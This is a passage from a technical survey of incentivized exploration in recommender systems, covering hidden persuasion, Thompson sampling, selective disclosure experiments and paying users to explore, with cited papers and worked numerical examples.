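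The system must also stick to its rule. Once it has found that A is worth 0.9, a system designed to benefit later users has reason to send the second user to B every time. But if users expected that, they could no longer infer anything about A from a recommendation for B, and they would take A. Che and Hörner suggest that a platform can make its restraint credible by limiting how many titles it recommends, so that users would notice any excess and could punish it by ignoring later recommendations. They also mention the music service Pandora, where experts spent about 20 minutes classifying each song, which limited how much the service could recommend.

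### The best policy for two options

The third user is easier to persuade than the second because the system has more valuable information to offer. In 25% of cases, it has recorded that A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 1, so following its recommendation gains the user 0.7 over taking A. In another 12.5%, it has recorded that A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1, a gain of 0.1. Together these cases give the third user an expected gain of 0.1875. B is still untried in 25% of cases, all with A worth 0.9. Sending the third user to B in all of them adds an expected loss of 0.4 × 25% = 0.1. The gain exceeds the loss, so the third user will accept, and the system always has both values by the time the fourth user arrives.

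The total regret of this policy is 0.5125, however many users follow. A planner who could order the second user to take B would have a regret of 0.5, so needing the users' agreement adds only 0.0125 in this example. Full openness has a regret of about 25 over a thousand users.

Kremer and colleagues worked out the best policy for any two options, A and B, with independent, noise-free values. The first user takes A. The second explores B if A's value is below a threshold, the third explores B if A's value is between that threshold and a higher one, and so on. Once someone has tried B, every later user gets the better option.

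In their example, A's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5 and B's anywhere from −5 to 5, so B has a mean of 0. A second user who knew A's value would try B only if A were negative, which has a one in six chance. If the user sees only a recommendation, the system can recommend B whenever A is worth 1 or less. A's average value in those cases is 0, the same as B's, so the user accepts and the chance of exploration doubles to one in three. When A is worth more than 1, the system leaves trying B to later users.

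The policy starts exploring at the lowest values of A because the user loses least by trying B when A is poor. This lets it explore in more cases for the same expected loss. B is also more likely to turn out better than A, which gives the next user a stronger reason to trust the system.

There is also an upper limit on the values of A at which exploration is worthwhile. For user t out of T, the limit v satisfies

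(T − t) · E[max(B − v, 0)] = v − μ_B.

The left side is the expected gain to later users, and the right side is the explorer's expected loss. In the running example, where A is worth 0.9, the break-even point is again eight later users.

Kremer and colleagues also proved that the number of users who might have to explore has a fixed limit, however many people use the system. The second user's gains and losses cancel out. The expected losses left for later users add up to the gap between the prior means, which is 0.1 in the example. Each later user can absorb at least a fixed amount of this total, because the system's information never becomes less valuable. The average loss per user, compared with what a planner who can give orders would achieve, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of users.

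These calculations assume that users know their place in the queue. If they think every position equally likely, the system can explore as freely as a planner who gives orders, because what is best for the average user is then best for each user in expectation. Drivers are in between, since they usually know whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. The less precisely users know their position, the closer the system can get to the ideal. But a policy that relies on this uncertainty gives users a reason to find out whether they are early, so Kremer and colleagues suggest that a planner may prefer the policy that works even when everybody knows their position.

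### Hiding exploration among sincere recommendations

When results are noisy, the system has to try each option many times, and Kremer and colleagues left the exact optimum as an open problem. Mansour and colleagues instead looked for a simple method that works well enough. Slivkins calls it hidden persuasion and describes it as follows for two options:

1. Recommend A to the first N₀ users.
2. For each later user, with a small probability ε, recommend whatever a standard bandit algorithm picks, and give that algorithm the result.
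3. Otherwise, recommend the option that looks best on the evidence from the first N₀ users and all earlier explorers.

Users can't tell a recommendation made in step 2 from one made in step 3. If ε is small enough, the recommendation is probably sincere, so users do best to follow it.

The initial samples in step 1 let the system learn if there is something bad about A. Without that possibility, nobody would have a reason to switch to B. These samples don't make the first users worse off, since they would have taken A without the system.

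The more firmly users believe in A, the more samples the system needs. Suppose each trial of A either succeeds or fails, and users expect a success rate of 60% from A and 50% from B. If their belief about A is as firm as if they had already seen ten trials, three failures in a row make A look worse than B. If it is as firm as if they had seen a hundred, it takes 21 failures in a row. Collecting more samples makes the system more likely to find good evidence against A, which lets it explore more often.

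To find a safe value for ε, let G be the expected value of B minus that of A, given everything the system has learned from the initial samples. Users will follow the recommendations if

ε < ⅓ · E[max(G, 0)].

The expected value on the right includes only the cases where the evidence favours B. In the running example, G is 0.2 if A is worth 0.3 and −0.4 if A is worth 0.9, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and ε must be below about 0.033. But the second user would accept any ε up to 0.5, the fair coin from before.

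The proof loses this factor of 15 in two steps. It allows for any bandit algorithm at all, including one that recommends A to explorers when B looks better. It therefore gives no credit for exploratory recommendations that happen to benefit the user. This leaves the condition

E[max(G, 0)] > ε · (2 · E[max(G, 0)] + μ_A − μ_B),

which in the example is 0.1 > 0.3ε, so the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The proof then replaces the bracket by 3, a crude upper limit that the bracket can never reach. The bracket is only 0.3 in the example, so this step costs another factor of ten.

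An operator who used the safe value would explore more slowly than necessary but still do far better than under full openness. If A is worth 0.9 and ε is 0.033, an average of about 29 users come before the first one who tries B. Each of them misses an expected gain of 0.05, for a total of about 1.5. Under full openness, a thousand users would miss a total of 50.

Over the long run, regret is at most N₀ plus 1/ε times the regret that the underlying bandit algorithm would have if it served only the explorers. About εT of T users are explorers. If the algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of users it serves, the total is roughly

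N₀ + (1/ε) · √(εT) = N₀ + √(T/ε).

Regret still grows with √T, but the need to persuade people multiplies it by 1/√ε. When ε is 0.033, that factor is about 5.5, so regret over a million users rises from about 1,000 to about 5,500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The factor can be much larger when users have little reason to doubt A. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the evidence favours B, and that B's advantage in that case is only 0.2. The safe bound allows one explorer in 1,500 users and multiplies regret by about 39.

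Mansour and colleagues' original version divides users into groups of L and picks one at random from each group to explore. If the explorer always gets B, it is enough that

L ≥ 1 + (μ_A − μ_B) / E[max(G, 0)],

as long as the system has also collected enough initial samples. L is 2 in the running example, which matches the fair coin exactly. In the case with the 1% chance, and with the same prior means, L is 51. An operator who knows what the explorers will get can therefore explore far more often than the general bound suggests.

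Their main result is that this method can turn any bandit algorithm into an incentive-compatible one. Kremer and colleagues' earlier method for noisy results handled only two options and had a regret of about T^(2/3). Mansour and colleagues reduced the regret to about √T and allowed more options. With more than two, the system tests them one at a time, starting with those that users expect to be best. A user who is recommended the fifth option must have reason to believe that it beats the four they initially expected to be better, so the system needs evidence about all four first.

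The method also works when the system tailors recommendations to what it knows about each user, and even when its goals differ from the user's. Mansour and colleagues mention a vendor who favours expensive products and a planner who wants to identify the worst options so that regulators can ban them. Each recommendation would still be the user's best choice given what the user knows. Incentive compatibility therefore doesn't show that a system explores for its users' benefit or settle whether the steering is manipulative.

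### The price of incentives

In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, Sellke and Slivkins (2020) studied how much performance a system loses because users must agree to its recommendations. They call this loss the price of incentives. Hidden persuasion multiplies regret for as long as the system runs, but they showed that a system can instead take a one-time loss at the beginning and then use ordinary Thompson sampling.

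Thompson sampling, which recommends each option with the probability that it is the best one, would fail with the second user in the running example. B has a 50% chance of being better whether A turned out to be worth 0.3 or 0.9, so the system recommends B half the time either way. The recommendation therefore gives the user no information about A, and the user still prefers A by 0.1. Once the system has tried both options, however, it recommends B only when B is better, and users who get that recommendation gain 0.4 on average compared with taking A.

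Sellke and Slivkins proved that this works in general when the options' values are independent. Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible once the system has at least

N = C · log(1/b) / a²

samples of every option, where C is a fixed constant. To find a, take each pair of options and calculate how much the first beats the second on average, counting zero whenever it doesn't; a is the smallest result. The other quantity, b, is the smallest probability that any given option is the best. In the example a is 0.2 and b is 0.5. The required number doesn't depend on how many users the system will serve. If all options have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling needs no initial samples at all.

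Once the recommendations are incentive-compatible, they stay that way. A user's expected advantage from following a recommendation for option i instead of taking j is

E[(estimate of i − estimate of j) · P(i is best)] / P₀(i is best),

where P₀ is the probability before any evidence. The denominator never changes. A good result for i raises both its estimated value and the probability that it is best, while a bad result lowers both. Because the two move together, new evidence can only increase the average of their product. For j the opposite holds, since a good result for j makes it less likely that i is best. The advantage of following the recommendation therefore never shrinks from one user to the next.

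The system has to fix in advance when it switches to Thompson sampling. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, users could infer from the timing how an option had performed. For instance, suppose they know that the system spends a long time on an option only if it is good. Someone who got a recommendation for that option unusually early could conclude that it had done badly and refuse it.

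This leaves the problem of collecting the initial samples. Mansour and colleagues' method could take a number of rounds that grew exponentially with the number of options. Sellke and Slivkins reduced this number by using earlier exploration to make more exploration possible. The system starts by exploring a new option with only a tiny probability. If it does explore, it can then make some well-founded recommendations for that option, among which it can hide more exploratory ones. The chance that the system has explored the option can therefore grow by a constant percentage in each phase. If that chance starts at 0.1% and grows by 10% per phase, it reaches 100% after 73 phases. With a constant chance of 0.1% per phase, the system would need a thousand phases on average.

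The number of rounds now typically grows only polynomially with the number of options, but it still grows exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs, meaning how certain they are of the options' values. Sellke and Slivkins proved that no incentive-compatible method can avoid this exponential growth when each trial either succeeds or fails. Exploration should therefore be much easier for a new service whose users have few fixed opinions than for one whose users are convinced they already know every option.

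With two options, strong beliefs about one don't cause an exponential delay if users are uncertain about the other. A familiar restaurant is therefore less of an obstacle to exploring a new one than the general result suggests. This exception doesn't extend to cases with two or more familiar options. Operators can also get around the delay by paying for the initial samples, but then they aren't relying on recommendation alone.

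### Options that share features

These results assume that trying one option gives no information about another. In most catalogues, options share features, so trying one jazz album gives some information about others. The standard model uses a linear formula like that of Bastani and colleagues, but its d numbers describe the option instead of the user. Sellke had already shown that Thompson sampling works in this setting after enough initial exploration, but that collecting the initial data can require a number of users that grows exponentially with d.

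*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) found that the number of users needed grows polynomially with d, rather than exponentially, when the system can adjust its recommendations smoothly. In the paper's model, the available options form a ball, so the system can recommend any direction in the space of features.

Suppose a music service has to choose between two fixed playlists, one mostly rock and the other mostly jazz. Users expect to prefer rock, and weak evidence for jazz doesn't change which playlist is better for them. If the service can vary the mix, the same evidence makes it best to add a little jazz, and users will accept the change because it is in their interest. Their reactions provide more evidence about jazz, which may justify a larger change.

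Schiffer and Sellke's algorithm works in a similar way. It first constructs a rare signal. After that signal, the features already explored have no expected value, so a user loses nothing by trying an unexplored one. The result gives a slight reason to tilt later recommendations toward that feature, and each round at least doubles the tilt. Even if the tilt starts at a millionth of its full size, it reaches full size after about 20 doublings.

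The ball matters because it has no corners. When the options form a shape with corners and the default option is at a corner, a small amount of evidence does not change the best choice. Schiffer and Sellke expect their method to extend to other smooth shapes, but a catalogue of separate films or restaurants is not smooth. The result seems most relevant where a system can mix or adjust its options, as with playlists. The guarantee is also slightly weaker when a service then uses Thompson sampling, because a user might sometimes gain very slightly by ignoring the advice.

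### When no recommendation can persuade anyone

Suppose A is worth either 0.55 or 0.65 instead of 0.3 or 0.9. Its prior mean is still 0.6, but its value can no longer fall below B's mean of 0.5. The first user takes A. The second knows that B is untried and that A is worth more than B's mean, whatever the first user found, and takes A too. The third can work out that both earlier users took A, so the system still has no evidence about B. The same reasoning applies to every later user, so nobody ever tries B, although it is better than A half the time. A thousand users lose about 200 in total.

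Sellke and Slivkins proved that, when options are independent, a system can get users to explore an option if and only if every other option has some chance of being worth less than that option's prior mean, apart from some degenerate cases. When options are correlated, exploration can be impossible for other reasons. For example, if the value of A gives no information about the difference between A and B, no amount of experience with A can make B look better than A.

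Under this condition, information asymmetry alone isn't always enough to get users to explore. The system must have information that could have changed the user's mind. If trials of A can't provide it, the operator has to pay people to try B or get evidence about B from somewhere else.

### Introducing a new product

In Che and Hörner's model, users arrive continuously and decide whether to try a new product, such as a film, that is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Trying it costs c, which includes the value of what they could have done instead. The chance that it is good, p₀, is lower than c, so nobody would try it without advice. The alternative's value is already known, so experience with it can't make the film look better, and the model relies on evidence from elsewhere.

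The system gets its first evidence from its own research or from fans who watch everything. If the product is good, conclusive proof eventually arrives, and it arrives faster when more people try the product. A bad product never produces such proof. Once the system has proof, it recommends the product to everyone. Before that, it can recommend the product to a random share of users as if it had proof, which Che and Hörner call "spam".

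Suppose no proof has arrived and the system now puts the chance that the product is good at p. The largest share of users it can spam without losing their trust is

share = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / ((1 − p₀)(c − p)).

One of Che and Hörner's numerical examples sets c at ⅔ and p₀ at ½. The formula then gives these limits:

| System's estimate that the product is good, without proof | Chance that proof has arrived by then, as users see it | Largest share of users it can spam |
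|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 9% | 15% |
| 40% | 17% | 25% |
| 35% | 23% | 32% |

Over-recommendation starts at zero because users know that no proof can have arrived at the moment of release. As time passes, they find it more plausible that a recommendation rests on proof, so the system can mix in more recommendations that don't. Meanwhile, if proof still hasn't arrived, the system's estimate that the product is good falls. In this example, the system stops over-recommending when that estimate reaches about 35%, because the expected benefit to later users no longer exceeds the explorers' losses.

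The system therefore recommends an unproven product most heavily just before dropping it. The last users to explore are the least likely to like the product. The system estimates their chance of liking it at 35%, but they would try it only if they thought the chance was at least 67%.

A planner who could order users to try the product would have everyone try it from the start and would stop at the same estimate. Needing users' agreement therefore slows the collection of evidence but doesn't change how much the system collects before giving up.

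Research by the platform replaces some of the users' trials. It also makes recommendations more credible, which allows more exploration, and that exploration makes later recommendations more credible. With no research and no fans, the system starts with no credibility, and exploration never begins. Che and Hörner cite Pandora's classification of songs by some 450 attributes as an example of such research.

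The same pattern appears when users have different tastes that the system knows. The system first recommends the product to the people most likely to enjoy it, then gradually to others. It can also spam people more often if they give up less by trying the product. Both policies place more of the early burden on users who stand to lose less from a bad recommendation.

Researchers have proposed that search engines shuffle results at random so that new pages get some visitors. Che and Hörner's theory supports doing this, but only rarely enough that users still expect the top results to be good. It also suggests that slightly inflated product ratings can be useful if they lead people to try new things. However, sellers have their own reasons to inflate ratings, and a platform that doesn't control them will lose its credibility.

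Public ratings leave much less room for exploration than private recommendations. If everyone can see that a system is recommending a film to only some of its users, they know that it has no proof and ignore the recommendation. Starting to recommend the film to everyone on a planned date would fail too, because users know that proof is very unlikely to arrive at exactly that moment. The best policy for public ratings is to start recommending the film to everyone at a random time, so that users can't tell whether the change reflects new evidence. Exploration is slower on average than with private recommendations, and users as a whole are worse off.

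## What happens when users have their own information and beliefs

A system can only persuade users to explore if it can predict what they will make of a recommendation. The basic theory therefore makes several assumptions:

- The system and its users share the same prior.
- Users know the rule behind the recommendations, and the system keeps to that rule.
- Users work out correctly what a recommendation implies, and accept it even when they are indifferent.
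- Users know nothing about earlier users' experiences except what the system tells them.

All of these are doubtful for real users. Researchers have found ways to do without each of them in some settings, but these methods often change who does the exploring.

### Outside information

Drivers hear traffic reports on the radio, and diners hear about restaurants from friends. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) examines how such outside information affects exploration.

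In their main example, option A is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, while option B is worth 1 with 40% probability and otherwise 0. The first user takes A, which has the higher mean. If nobody had outside information, the system could recommend B to the second user whenever A was worth less than 0.799. A's average value in those cases is just under B's average of 0.4, so a user who hears only the recommendation does best to accept it. The system could then send the third user to B in the remaining cases.

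Suppose that each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing what all earlier users chose and got. A user who knows that A is worth 0.7 will refuse B. The system can't tell who has seen the history, and a recommendation is incentive-compatible only if everyone who might receive it would be willing to follow it. The system can therefore recommend B only when A is worth less than 0.4. In the other 60% of cases, nobody ever tries B, although in 40% of those cases B is worth 1. The average loss is 0.072 per user, or about 72 over a thousand users.

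The problem disappears if the system knows which users have seen the history. It can recommend what those users would choose anyway and explore with everyone else. An operator therefore has a reason to find out what its users already know.

If a recommender can't find out what users know and believe, its design can drop the requirement that every user follow its recommendations. Chakarov and colleagues assume only that users avoid dominated options. An option is dominated if another option is at least as good in every situation the user considers possible and better in at least one. Users may choose any option that isn't dominated, for any reason.

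In the example, the system can then recommend B as it would if nobody had outside information. If A is worth 0.7, informed users refuse B and uninformed users accept it. The system repeats the recommendation until somebody accepts, which takes two attempts on average. If only one user in ten were uninformed, it would take ten attempts. Once someone has tried B, the system can recommend the better option to everyone, and the average loss per user shrinks towards zero.

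This solution puts the whole burden of exploration on users without outside information. An informed user who refuses B loses nothing and may benefit later from what an uninformed user discovers. If better-connected or more experienced users are better informed, the users who explore will mostly be the less connected and less experienced ones. Chakarov and colleagues don't discuss this, but it seems to follow directly from their method.

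Giving users this freedom also changes what the system has to tell them. Suppose A is certainly worth 0.5 and B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Both have a mean of 0.5, so the first user may take either one, and the system can't control which. Chakarov and colleagues solve this by sending the second user a number. If the first user took B, the number is B's actual value. If the first user took A, the system makes up a number between 0.5 and 1. A second user who receives 0.8 knows that either B is worth 0.8 or nobody has tried it and its mean is still 0.5. B is at least as good as A in both cases and better in one, so the user takes it. The second user knows the rule and makes no mistake, but a real service could hardly defend reporting a rating that nobody gave.

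For five of the paper's examples, the table shows whether the average loss per user can shrink towards zero. The middle column assumes users follow any advice that isn't clearly bad for them, and the last column assumes they may take any undominated option.

| Example | Obedient users | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Two options with equal means, no outside information | Yes | Yes |
| Each user sees the history with a probability of one half | No | Yes |
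| Every user sees the history | No | No |
| Two possible priors, two options | Yes | Yes |
| Two possible priors, three options | Yes | No |

When every user sees the history, no message can help, because the system has nothing to tell them that they don't already know.

In the last example, users can't agree on a prior. Either A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.5, or the other way round. A third option, C, is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 0.55. If C turns out to be worth 0.25, users know that either A or B is twice as good, but not which. Switching to either one risks getting nothing, so staying with C is never clearly inferior, and users may stay with it permanently. An obedient user would try A when asked, and the result would show everyone which of the two is better.

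These are only examples, and Chakarov and colleagues leave open the general question of which kinds of outside information still allow exploration. They also assume that a single trial reveals an option's value.

Small amounts of inertia can prevent exploration too. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, B is equally likely to be worth 0.48 or 0.51, and users won't switch for an expected gain of 0.04 or less. The first user may take B, since its expected value is only 0.005 lower than A's. The system then learns nothing about A and can't give the next user a reason to switch. If everyone stays with B, the average loss is about 0.25 per user.

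However, users' tolerance for small losses helps exploration if it leads them to follow the recommendation rather than their habits. Li, Cheng and Dai (2026), in *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates*, assume that users follow advice as long as they expect to lose no more than a fixed "incentive budget" by doing so. A larger budget shortens the initial period in which the system has to collect data on every option. An operator would have to measure whether users lean towards the advice or towards what they already do.

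### Unknown beliefs and an unknown place in the queue

In the running example, users thought A's two values, 0.3 and 0.9, were equally likely, so the system could recommend B to the second user half the time after finding that A is worth 0.9. Someone who thought 0.9 twice as likely as 0.3 would refuse a recommendation of B under that rule, and would accept it only if the system recommended B at most a quarter of the time when A is worth 0.9. A system that doesn't know what each user believes would have to explore slowly enough for its most sceptical users.

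Mansour and colleagues had already reduced what the system needs to know about users' beliefs, but their method still requires all users to rank the options in the same order and the system to know that order. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes this requirement. In its model, users can hold conflicting beliefs that the system knows nothing about, but users must be unsure how many people used the system before them.

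Users who could be anywhere in the queue share the planner's interest, as Kremer and colleagues remarked, but even a little uncertainty can be enough. Suppose the system always sends the second user to B and gives everyone after that the better option. A user who knows they are second expects to lose 0.1 and refuses. Now suppose two users each know only that they are second or third, with equal probability. One of them gets a recommendation for B:

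| Position | Probability of being there and getting B | Expected gain compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 50% | −0.1 |
| Third | 25% | +0.4 |

The third user gets B only if it is worth 1, so the gain is large. A user who gets this recommendation gains about 0.07 on average by accepting it. The system can now explore as fast as a planner who gives orders.

When results are noisy, the system needs more trials and users need to be less certain of their position. Ramalingam and colleagues' general argument uses swap regret, a stricter version of ordinary regret. It measures how much users could have gained by replacing every recommendation for one option with another, such as taking A whenever the system recommended B. Over L users, the average is

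(1/L) · max over φ of Σ [u_t(φ(I_t)) − u_t(I_t)],

where I_t is the option recommended to user t, u_t gives the value of each option to that user, and φ is any rule for replacing one option with another.

A user who is recommended B but considers taking A is considering such a swap. If they think they are equally likely to be any of those L users, their expected gain from the swap is the average gain over the L positions. If swap regret is zero, no swap gains anything on average, so following the advice is the user's best choice. This holds whatever the user believes about the options, because the algorithm's guarantee covers every possible sequence of values.

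Real algorithms have some swap regret, so Ramalingam and colleagues prove that following the advice is an approximate equilibrium. If everyone else follows it, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by doing something else. For a recommendation of option i, that amount is at most

average swap regret / probability that the system recommends i.

If the average swap regret is 0.01 and the user expects a recommendation for B 20% of the time, they gain at most 0.05 by ignoring one. The bound is weak for options the system rarely recommends. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that each user gives every option a reasonable chance of being clearly the best. When an option is clearly the best, an algorithm with low regret has to recommend it most of the time, so users can expect to see each option recommended reasonably often.

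How uncertain users must be about their place in the queue depends on the algorithm. Ramalingam and colleagues use one that keeps total regret over any stretch of the queue to roughly √T, where T is the number of users. For a user who could be anywhere within a window of L places, average regret is about √T/L, which is small only if L is much larger than √T. With a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret is 0.1 for a window of 10,000 places and 0.01 for a window of 100,000.

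Ramalingam and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a user who expects to be customer 113,495, give or take about 500 places. With a million users, the bound on average regret over such a window is about 1, the maximum possible, so it guarantees nothing. An operator could lower the bound to about 0.03 by tuning the algorithm to windows of 1,000 places, but the algorithm would then no longer guarantee low regret over the whole run.

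Low ordinary regret is enough if users believe the options' values change only slowly. This makes the result more practical, since algorithms with low ordinary regret are easier to build when the system sees only the results of the options people choose. It also means the theory covers services whose options get better or worse over time, which most earlier work excluded.

The uncertainty seems realistic for a service that has been running for years, since few people know how many others have already tried a route or a restaurant. It is much less realistic on launch day, or when a page shows that an item has no reviews. The guarantee also depends on what users believe about their position rather than their true position. Ramalingam and colleagues allow a user's true position to fall outside the range the user considers possible. An early user who wrongly thinks they are late will accept advice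 that mostly benefits others, and this counts as a success under the theory. Whether people can consent to exploration before they know their position is a separate question.

### Trusting the system to keep to its rule

All these methods require users to believe that the system follows its stated rule. Suppose users in the running example think there is a 25% chance that, when A is worth 0.9, the system cheats by sending the second user to B every time instead of half the time. An honest system then has to explore only one third of the time, instead of half, for users to keep following its recommendations. If users think the chance of cheating is 50%, an honest system can't explore with the second user at all.

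Users cannot check the algorithm's rule from a single recommendation. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) note that users must either trust that following the advice is in their interest, which is "a lot to take on faith", or verify it, for which they would need detailed knowledge of the algorithm and considerable skill with probabilities.

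### How people respond to selective messages

Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason about a sender's motives as the theory assumes. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran one with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each round paired a sender with a receiver. The computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked with one of four letters. The best letter was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one.

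The sender saw the urn's colour and all the balls, and could choose one or three balls to show the receiver, depending on the session. Senders couldn't fake a ball. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more if the guess was high, and receivers earned more if it was accurate.

Suppose the sender can show one ball and shows one with the best letter. If the computer drew only that ball, the letter is good evidence for the red urn, and the correct guess for the probability of red is about 0.82. If the sender picked it from 50 balls, the letter is very weak evidence, because almost any 50 balls from the yellow urn include at least one with the best letter. The correct guess in that case was still slightly above one half, about 0.55 according to the paper's regressions, because some senders held back misleading balls. Receivers guessed 0.82 on average in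 the first case and 0.64 in the second.

Receivers therefore understood that the sender was choosing what to show, but they didn't allow for it enough. When the sender could choose among 50 balls instead of having no choice, receivers lowered their guesses for messages of the same quality by about two thirds as much as they should have. This held whether senders could show one ball or three. Farina and colleagues used data from only the last 15 of 30 rounds, and receivers saw all the sender's balls after every round. Users of a real platform get no such feedback and may well do worse.

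Senders were more honest than the theory predicts. When they could show three of 50 balls, 17% of them showed their best balls if the urn was red but tended not to if it was yellow. These senders earned less than those who showed their best balls whatever the urn's color. Some people evidently avoid deceiving others even without a binding rule, but it would be unwise to expect the same of a company whose revenue depends on the result.

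The experiment suggests that users may take a platform's messages too much at face value, though it doesn't test exploration directly. Its senders didn't commit to a rule, wanted the same thing whatever the truth was, and showed evidence instead of giving advice. If users treat every recommendation as sincere, a system can explore far more than incentive compatibility allows before anyone refuses. The fact that users follow the advice would then be poor evidence that it serves them. Users could also make the opposite error when recommendations come without evidence, since a user who infers nothing from a recommendation for B will stay with A.

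Farina and colleagues also found that requiring senders to show a certain number of balls would make little difference when senders had many to choose from, because they nearly always showed as many as they could. By the same reasoning, a law that made platforms show at least three reviews would achieve little if they could pick any three out of fifty.

### Showing past outcomes instead of giving advice

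Immorlica and colleagues designed a system that gives no recommendations. Each user sees the choices and results of some earlier users, can take this information at face value, and picks whatever looks best to them.

Before anyone arrives, the system decides whose results each user will see. For example, it might show user 500 the results of users 1 to 20. This removes selection bias, because the system can't pick results that make an option look good if it chooses before any results exist.

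The design's second rule is that a user who sees someone's result also sees everything that person saw. Otherwise, a user who saw that user 20 chose B might wonder whether user 20 had good evidence for it. With the same evidence, they learn nothing more from the choice itself. Immorlica and colleagues prove that a user with any prior then draws the same conclusions as if someone had fixed all the earlier choices in advance. Users don't have to know the rest of the policy or think about the system's motives, but they do have to trust that the system followed both rules. To support that trust, the system could publish its plan in advance, and an auditor could compare the plan with what users saw.

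The model also allows more variation in how people judge evidence. Users can be optimistic about some options and pessimistic about others, and the system doesn't need information about their biases. They can judge an option as they like while they have only a few results for it, but after that their estimate must stay within 1/(16√N) of the average of N results. With a hundred ratings, the estimate can differ from the average by only 0.6 percentage points, much less than the average would typically vary by chance.

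Exploration comes from chance differences between small groups. The system divides early users into "focus groups", and each member sees only the results of earlier members of the same group. Suppose half of all viewers dislike film A, and one bad result is enough to make the next viewer in a group try film B. With 20 groups, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that every group's first viewer likes A and so no second viewer tries B. Later users see the results of all the groups.

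This would fail in the running example, where A always gives the same result. If A is worth 0.9, every group finds this out and nobody tries B. Immorlica and colleagues assume that each option succeeds between a third and two thirds of the time, which ensures that, by chance, each option does well in some groups and badly in others.

The two-level design explores by a fixed amount even when one option is obviously better. Adding a middle level makes exploration respond to the evidence. Each set of users in the middle sees the results of a different batch of focus groups. If one film is much better, every batch shows this and everyone in the middle chooses it. If the films are close, some batches favour A by luck and others favour B, so both films get more viewers where more evidence is needed. Further levels refine this process. With L levels, regret grows roughly as T to the power 2^(L−1)/(2^L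 − 1):

| Levels | Regret grows as | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| Many | about √T | 1,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal here. With a million users, the formula for the two-level design gives about 24,000 focus groups. If each had ten members, nearly a quarter of all users would be in one. The settings in the proof for three levels would require about 26 million groups, far more than there are users. An operator could probably manage with many fewer, but the proof doesn't establish how many would be enough.

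The burden falls on the users who see little of the evidence, especially members of the focus groups. The system withholds other users' results from them, so some make worse choices, though it doesn't steer them towards an option that looks worse on the evidence they have. In hidden persuasion, the system also withholds what it knows, and then advises some users against their own interest. The focus groups seem easier to defend, though their members might not agree if they knew what later users would see. In one version, every user sees a substantial share of all earlier results, which makes this less of a problem.

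The groups also have to stay independent. If everyone can see what a few early users experienced, perhaps because those users are celebrities who talk about it elsewhere, all the groups may settle on the same inferior option. Slow feedback causes a similar failure within a group. If the first several members choose before any results appear, they may all take A, and the next members will see so much evidence for A that they never try B. Platforms that process feedback in batches several hours apart would have to space out each group's members so that earlier results appear before the next member chooses.

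## Paying explorers and moving the cost to platforms or sellers

Persuasion works only while the system has information that users lack. An operator who would rather disclose everything can pay users to explore. In the running example, a user who knows that A is worth 0.9 and that B has an expected value of 0.5 will try B for a payment of 0.4. If A is worth 0.3, users will try B without payment, so the expected payment before anyone knows A's value is 0.2. Paying users to explore reduces regret over a thousand users from about 25 to 0.5 and shifts the explorer's expected loss to the platform.

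Each later user has an expected gain of 0.05. To recover the 0.4, the platform needs eight later users if it captures their whole gain, 80 if it captures a tenth through fees or advertising, and 800 if it captures a hundredth. A small platform may therefore refuse to pay for exploration that would benefit its users as a group.

The platform can pay explorers less if it withholds information. A second user who doesn't know A's value expects B to be only 0.1 worse, so the platform could send that user to B every time by paying 0.1. This halves the expected cost, but a user who gives up 0.4 when A is worth 0.9 gets only 0.1 in return. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) shows that, with enough users, a system that combines selective information with payments can come close to the best possible result on any budget above zero.

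### What a budget can buy

Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out what payment can achieve when users know everything the system knows. Each user picks the option with the highest sum of expected value and payment. Later results count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step into the future. Let OPT be the discounted total that a planner could expect by choosing for everyone, and let b be the payment budget as a share of OPT. The share of OPT that the platform can guarantee is then

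ρ = 1 − (√γ − √b)²,

for any b up to γ. The platform can guarantee anything below this share and nothing above it. If γ is 0.81 and b is 0.16, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the platform can guarantee 75% of OPT. Other budgets give these results:

| Payment budget, as a share of OPT | Guaranteed result, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 1% | 36% |
| 4% | 51% |
| 16% | 75% |
| 36% | 91% |
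| 81% | 100% |

The first 1% nearly doubles the guarantee, while the last nine percentage points cost more than all the rest together.

Under the policy behind the guarantee, the platform lets the next user choose freely with some probability. Otherwise, it pays the user to take the option that a far-sighted planner would pick. Letting users choose freely more often saves the platform money, but discoveries come later and are therefore worth less.

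The formula describes the worst case, in which a safe option competes with a huge number of others that are almost always worthless but occasionally extremely valuable. The running example is far easier: with a thousand users and no discounting, OPT is about 800, and an expected payment of 0.2 (0.025% of OPT) achieves nearly all of it. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the cost of exploration, and an operator can expect to pay much less in most cases.

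### Who needs less payment

Differences in taste reduce how much a platform must pay users to explore, much as they reduce the need for deliberate exploration. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) models options with several attributes, such as a restaurant's price and spiciness, which users weigh differently. The platform knows how tastes vary across the population but not what the current user wants. It pays users to try an option only if few people have tried it and the next user is unlikely to choose it without payment.

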